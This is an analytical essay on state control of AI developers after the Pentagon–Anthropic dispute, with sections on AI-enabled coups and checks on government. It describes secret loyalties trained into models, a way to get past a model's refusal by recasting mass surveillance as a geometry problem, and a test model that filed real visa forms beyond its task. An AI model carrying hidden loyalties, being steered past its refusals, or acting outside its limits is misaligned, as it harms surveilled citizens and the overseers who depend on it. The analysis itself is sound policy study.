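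The majority's reading could apply far beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or whether a cloud company would be one if it threatened to cut off a customer who didn't pay. A court could reply that these refusals are foreseeable and visible, unlike a model's refusals. But almost every software supplier can change how its product works, so the word "manipulate" sets no obvious limit.

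On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 3 December.

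Full courts rarely agree to rehear a panel's decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will in this case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, but the dissent and the conflict with California should also help Anthropic.

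### Replacing Claude

For now, the D.C. ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon contract work, while the California injunction blocks the wider measures. The exact boundary between the two is uncertain. Some lawyers tell contractors to treat the exclusion as fully in force, but Steptoe notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

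Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Ten days after that deadline, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) still described the move as unfinished. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and the May agreements support his claim. But the delay shows how much a customer can depend on a model it has built into classified systems.

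On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work, which did not rule out other uses. He said Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions in the California order, so he was either speaking loosely or interpreting the two restrictions very broadly.

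Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The company kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon got other models without those restrictions. The government controlled what it bought but did not gain control of the developer.

### The Defense Production Act

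Hegseth's alternative threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would have done the opposite by forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon. The act dates from 1950, and Congress has to renew most of it periodically. Its best-known power is the priority system behind the DX rating described earlier. It also lets the president direct how companies allocate scarce materials and services. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators.

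The government has already applied the act to AI developers once. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make companies report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No one has tested whether the act could remove a usage restriction. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are terms of sale. The government could reply that Anthropic had already relaxed many terms for the Pentagon, so the last two were not really fixed, and that the government wanted the same weights Anthropic was already delivering.

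An order to train a new model without refusals would be harder to defend. The government would be demanding a product that does not exist, and Anthropic could argue that choosing what a model will say is a form of speech. A reluctant developer's engineers might also work slowly or badly, and officials would struggle to prove it. The act probably works better for getting chips, electricity and existing models than for getting a developer's best work.

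Seizing a company outright needs clearer authority. President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress.

### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is growing state control of private AI developers through contracts, rules and security demands, without ownership. The term is useful because a government can gain much of an owner's power this way, but it can mislead if people apply it to every regulation. An aviation regulator, for example, can ground an unsafe aircraft without running the airline.

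A reasonable test of control is whether officials can direct a particular company's decisions about how its systems are trained, used or run, rather than set limits that apply to everyone. Some American measures suggest this kind of control. In its contracts, the Pentagon asks for special models and advance knowledge of future ones, and the General Services Administration's draft clause would extend to the choice of training data. If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, it gives officials a strong threat to use in any negotiation over terms.

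Other measures do not meet the test. The voluntary accord of 2026 relies on auditors whom the companies hire. The designation of Anthropic excluded its products but did not give the government control of the company, although other developers will have noticed the consequences of refusing. So far the US government has gained the most control over use, some over the training of its own versions, and very little over whether developers build frontier systems or run them for other customers.

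The state could gain influence over a frontier system without any dramatic step. Suppose a developer needs security clearances for half its researchers, a permit for its next data centre and a federal guarantee for its loans. An official who can delay all three can influence the next training run without a law. The company would comply with hints, so a court would have no order to review.

### How China's government controls developers

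The Chinese government also relies mostly on private developers, but it can influence more of their decisions and faces less resistance in court. The filing system for chatbots described earlier lets it influence how developers train and run them. American developers, by contrast, need no official permission to offer a chatbot.

In China, state investors can gain board seats through small shareholdings, as at ByteDance. The Communist Party has organisations inside many companies, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for their activities. These organisations may do anything from running study sessions to passing on political instructions, so their existence does not show how much control they have over a company.

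China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how much it adds, because the wording is broad and other laws already gave the security services wide powers. It matters in practice because developers have no way to refuse a demand. A Chinese developer that objected could not expect a judge to find that officials had punished it for its opinions, because China's courts work under the Party's leadership.

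The state can also influence the people and chips that developers depend on. Press reports in 2025 said that some DeepSeek staff faced limits on foreign travel, and that large technology companies had been told to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Technology export controls give officials a say in whether a company can sell its algorithms abroad.

The Ant Group case shows how quickly this power can work. In November 2020 regulators halted the payment company's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. The regulators also had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause. Anthropic, by contrast, completed a much larger share sale while its dispute with the Pentagon was still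 in court.

The Chinese state's control over AI has limits too. Local governments want successful companies, and officials who enforced every rule strictly would slow the developers they are counting on to catch up with America. Once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, neither the company nor Beijing can recall the copies that foreigners have downloaded.

A Chinese military unit can download the open model DeepSeek-R1 under a licence that does not ban military use, so it has no usage restriction to dispute with the developer. A developer's private objection would also leave no public court record. The absence of public disputes like Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers willingly do whatever the state asks.

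### A lawful order that the terms forbid

Suppose an intelligence agency legally buys the phone-location records of two million of its country's citizens from data brokers. The agency's director orders analysts to use an AI model to search the records for people who may have met a foreign spy, but the model supplier's terms forbid mass surveillance of citizens.

A government's control over an AI system depends partly on who owns it. If a state laboratory built the model, the government sets the terms of use and can change them immediately. If the state owns only 10% of the supplier, it can object at shareholders' meetings, but the company's managers make the decisions.

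If the contract forbids a use, the agency can ask for an exception, move the work to a supplier that permits all lawful uses, or break the contract. Moving is easy if the agency has several models on its network and hard if it has built all its software around one. A breach would entitle the supplier to end the contract and perhaps to claim damages, but on a classified network the supplier might never learn of it.

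The government can order the supplier to drop the restriction, and the supplier can sue. The supplier must comply while the case continues unless a judge suspends the order, in which case the restriction stays in place for now. The search is lawful either way, so the court would decide whether the state can force a company to help, and might never consider whether the surveillance is wise.

**Technical access.** The result now depends on where the model runs.

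| Arrangement | Can the search run today? | What can the supplier still do? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | Only until the supplier notices | Block the account |
| Closed model on the agency's network | Yes, unless training makes the model refuse | Withhold the next version |
| Open model on the agency's chips | Yes, after retraining if necessary | Nothing |
| State laboratory's model | Yes | There is no outside supplier |

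Claude Gov matched the second row. In that arrangement, a trained refusal is a real obstacle, but users can get around it. The analysts could avoid mentioning citizens or spies and ask which phones stayed within 50 metres of a certain phone for more than ten minutes. The model would receive a geometry problem and have no way to detect that the answer was a list of people to investigate.

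## Checks on the government that holds such systems

A human analyst given the same task might work out the purpose of the search and object. Every government depends on people who could object. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not do this, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

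Governments rely on soldiers to use force, officials to apply decisions to individual cases, and propagandists to win public support for those decisions. Any of these people can refuse, delay or leak an order, or resign. The worry about AI is that a government could replace them with obedient systems and so need fewer people's consent. This concern applies to cruel but legal policies as well as coups, and to elected governments as well as dictatorships.

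Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With only three people, it is 73%. Real people influence one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but the decisions of copies of one AI model are even less so. Twenty copies given the same order will usually do the same thing, so giving all 20 jobs to one model is a bit like asking one person. This could also help, because a model that reliably refuses unlawful orders would refuse in all 20 jobs.

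This reduction has already begun. The small Maven team in the Army exercises had far fewer people who might question a target than the wartime cell it matched.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a handful of people could use advanced AI to take over even an established democracy. They start from the fact that coups have always needed supporters. AXRP's long interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) opens with how people stage coups without AI.

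The next premise is that AI will become able to do those supporters' work, including fighting, hacking, planning and administration. The plotters must then be able to rely on the AI, and the table shows three ways they might ensure this.

| Route | How it would work | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Military or government AI obeys one leader rather than the law | A head of government or defence chief |
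| Secret loyalty | Developers train in a hidden allegiance that passes security tests and takes effect after deployment | Senior people at an AI developer |
| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best model for themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion | Officials or executives in charge of the leading project |

The argument also assumes that courts, legislatures and rival forces would notice too late or be too weak to respond. This is probably its least certain assumption, because it depends on how quickly AI improves and how widely it is shared.

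One objection is that the systems are unreliable, so a plotter who relied on them would be taking a great risk. In 2024 Maven reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Newer models also improvise. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing in 2026, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. This and other test runs filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications.

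A coup attempt can still do harm even if the AI is unreliable. A reply posted under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it a chance to pursue them.

Rival agencies are a second obstacle. The United States has several armed services, state governors with their own National Guard units, thousands of police forces and more than one frontier developer. A plotter would have to defeat or paralyse enough of them. This protection weakens if they all run the same model, since a hidden loyalty in that model could affect every force at once.

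People also still have to repair drones, load ammunition and keep power stations running, and they can strike. But they may not know what their work supports. A technician who replaces a failed chip in a data centre, for example, is not given a specific order that they could refuse.

Together, these objections make a coup by AI alone implausible with the systems of 2026, which mostly help human staff. They are less convincing against a gradual takeover, in which a government automates one office after another and nobody finds out until a crisis how few people are left who could refuse an order.

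Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, check models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent bodies. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

The first of these safeguards conflicts with what armed forces want to buy. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that seldom refuses, and the D.C. Circuit accepted trained refusals as a reason to exclude Anthropic. A commander who hears that a model would refuse to attack a parliament may reasonably wonder what else it would refuse. Legislators could ease that concern by writing a short list of forbidden orders into law and having an independent office test for exactly those refusals.

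### One project, several, or an international one

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the United States should merge its AGI developers or shut down all but the leader. The table's entries for the first two designs draw on that paper's analysis, and the entries for an international project are rougher.

| Design | Protection from theft | Racing | Concentration of power |
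|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but a bigger prize for spies | None between Western companies; could ease or worsen the race with China | Very high |
| Several private developers under regulation | More targets, though the state could require or supply strong security | Continues within limits set by regulators | Lower, unless one developer gets far ahead |
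| International project | More governments and staff with access, but members have less reason to steal | None between members; outsiders may still race | Shared between governments, but with one developer |

The effect of a merged American project on the race with China is hard to predict. Pooling American chips could extend the American lead and leave more time to slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic, and a government that had justified it to voters as a way to win a race would find it harder to pause.

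The effect on power is clearer. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor would force the project to sell its best models to the public. The project would also work more closely with the White House, because a president has time to deal with only a few developers. Forethought therefore concludes, very tentatively, that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

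A government could limit a single project to training and safety-testing the basic model, and have private companies adapt and sell it. It could also bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. These rules would help, but a project with no competitors could drop them more easily than a company can drop a product its customers want. Forethought found no plan that seemed nearly strong enough to prevent this.

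Even with several developers, one could automate its research and get far ahead of the others. The forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation.

A critic in the comments there compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous ones. More projects mean more draws, and the critic thinks one dangerous system could do more harm than a safe one could prevent. A co-author replied that a single responsible developer could rescue the rest, for example by finding a way to control advanced AI and proving that it works.

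Suppose five projects each have an independent 40% chance of learning to control their AI. The chance of safety is about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵) if one success protects everyone, but about 1% (0.4⁵) if all five must succeed. With a single project, it is 40% either way. The author thought one good developer could probably save the others at present, but that all of them might have to succeed once AI can design world-ending weapons. The critic doubted that companies would give rivals valuable safety methods, and thought regulation strict enough to prevent a disaster would amount to centralisation anyway.

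Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If one country ran that project, people elsewhere would have no vote. An international project would address this concern. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores collaboration between governments, though it describes most of its contents as work in progress.

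In an interview about the series, Forethought discusses Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for a coalition led by the United States. Intelsat treated satellites as commercial infrastructure. The American member's share began at about 61% and fell as other countries used the system more. A similar arrangement might attract the United States because it would have the largest say at first, but a majority partner could still ignore the others on important decisions. A satellite network also never gave its operator the means to overpower the other shareholders.

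### American checks in late 2026

The United States has several private AI developers and regulates them fairly lightly. The main new measures of autumn 2026 concern company conduct, while older laws and institutions restrain the government.

| Measure | Legal status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and federal statutes | Law | The government, when somebody can bring a case |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Internal policy | The Pentagon |
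| White House accord | Voluntary | No one legally; six companies made promises |
| Federal incident practices | Voluntary | No one |
| Senate reporting bill | Proposed in October | Large AI contractors, if it passes |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advisory | No one so far |

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose who can reach their model weights, how they secure their models, and whether a model has acted without prompting or evaded safeguards. They would also have to report thefts of weights and other national security incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws within seven days of recognising them as serious. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information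 was still complete.

The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The threshold would cover the 2025 contracts if it applies to their ceilings, but it would not cover OpenAI's if it applies to the money committed at signing.

These reports could reveal sabotage or a secret loyalty, so they address part of the coup argument. But they inform the Pentagon about its suppliers, and don't give anyone else the information about the Pentagon needed to address the worry about government power.

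The accord came out of a late September meeting between President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and AI executives. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In an interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He said companies are responsible if their AI breaks into a website, and that the Force was considering compulsory incident reports.

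The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Its first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its report is to cover civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, so it could propose limits on the government. But the Force reports to President Trump and his chief of staff, and officials who might need restraining are helping to write its advice. Hindustan Times lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, is a vice chair and is designing the system for reporting incidents.

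The day after that meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. It defines a control incident as a significant action that the system's operator did not instruct and that breaks the operator's limits. This definition fits accidents such as the visa applications, but it would not cover an AI agent that obeyed an official's order to compile an illegal list of opponents.

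The founding memo of the Justice Department's task force similarly concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Those individuals could include officials, but the department is badly placed to investigate the president, to whom it answers.

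### Rules for the government itself

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to check that a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Brennan Center, broad human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may meet this standard. A 2024 national security memorandum called for tests to find and reduce privacy risks, but agencies could waive safeguards that created "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Presidents can also rewrite such policies on their own. President Trump signed a new directive on AI in national security in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

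Policies also need people to enforce them. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and ended most of its civilian-protection work. Each large department has an inspector general who investigates waste and abuse. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general. The defence secretary can also stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must be notified.

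Courts are a stronger check because they can issue orders, as the California ruling for Anthropic showed. But someone has to sue, and people under secret surveillance seldom know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Anthropic could sue because officials had announced its punishment on social media.

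Congress can cut off money, demand documents and change the law, though the Brennan Center found that Congress had done very little about military AI. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved some rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put firm limits in the annual defence policy bill.

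Oversight should increase from 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over the congressional committees. Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the House and Senate armed services committees again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. Subpoenas need only a committee majority, so they are a more realistic check for the next two years than a law President Trump would have to sign.

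### Germany and China

German law gives soldiers more room to refuse orders than most countries' laws do. They may disobey an order that violates human dignity, and must disobey one that would require them to commit a crime. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. The court held that freedom of conscience protected his refusal.

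Any German soldier can also complain directly to a commissioner whom parliament elects. Both safeguards would weaken if software did the soldier's job, because a program has no conscience for a court to protect. Parliament's power to approve armed missions abroad would not weaken in this way, since it applies whoever or whatever does the fighting. Courts can also restrain automated policing. In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police automatically analyse large collections of personal data. Hesse used Palantir's software for this.

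In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands them, and political officers share authority with commanders throughout the ranks. The system is meant to prevent the army from refusing the Party's orders, and no independent court or legislature can intervene on a soldier's behalf.

Individuals have still refused orders. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. The Communist Party replaced him, the army went in, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His refusal caused the Party some delay and embarrassment but did not save the protesters.

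The Chinese Communist Party's leaders still distrust their generals. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. This distrust gives the leaders a reason to prefer AI systems to officers, but they would then have to trust the engineers who trained those systems.

### When a company refuses

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions raises the question of whether companies should be able to stop a government at all.

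Refusal is arguably a check because a free country has many institutions that can decline to help. Anthropic's refusal made officials explain in public, and then in court, why they wanted the restrictions removed, although it did not prevent the Pentagon from building its own model or buying someone else's. A supplier's terms may also be the only obstacle to using AI on the personal data that agencies buy without a judge's approval.

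The argument against letting AI companies restrict government use of their systems is that voters can't remove an executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as they can a president. Companies also have commercial interests, and their judgement may be poor. In 2022 Elon Musk, by his own account, refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. He feared escalation and may have been right, but his refusal meant that one businessman limited what an ally's navy could do.

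OpenAI has tried to take a position between the two. In its July 2026 principles, it says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But it says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and automating high-stakes decisions. It supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, which would move some of these decisions to Congress.

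A company's refusal matters less, both as a threat to democracy and as a protection for it, when the government can easily switch to another supplier. Anthropic could delay the Pentagon but not stop it, because other companies were willing to take its place. If only one company had a capable model, its refusal could prevent a serious abuse, or leave the country without a defence that voters wanted. The risk of losing that defence is a good reason for a government to keep several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues also recommend this, but for the opposite purpose of limiting what any one group can seize.

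Company refusals also depend on employees. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested. A developer that replaced most of its engineers with AI would have fewer people to protest, and its chief executive could accept a government's terms without worrying about resignations.

Legislation would avoid much of the legitimacy problem. The Brennan Center supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process. Such a law would apply to an agency whichever AI model it used, while Anthropic's restriction on surveillance applies only to customers who use Claude.
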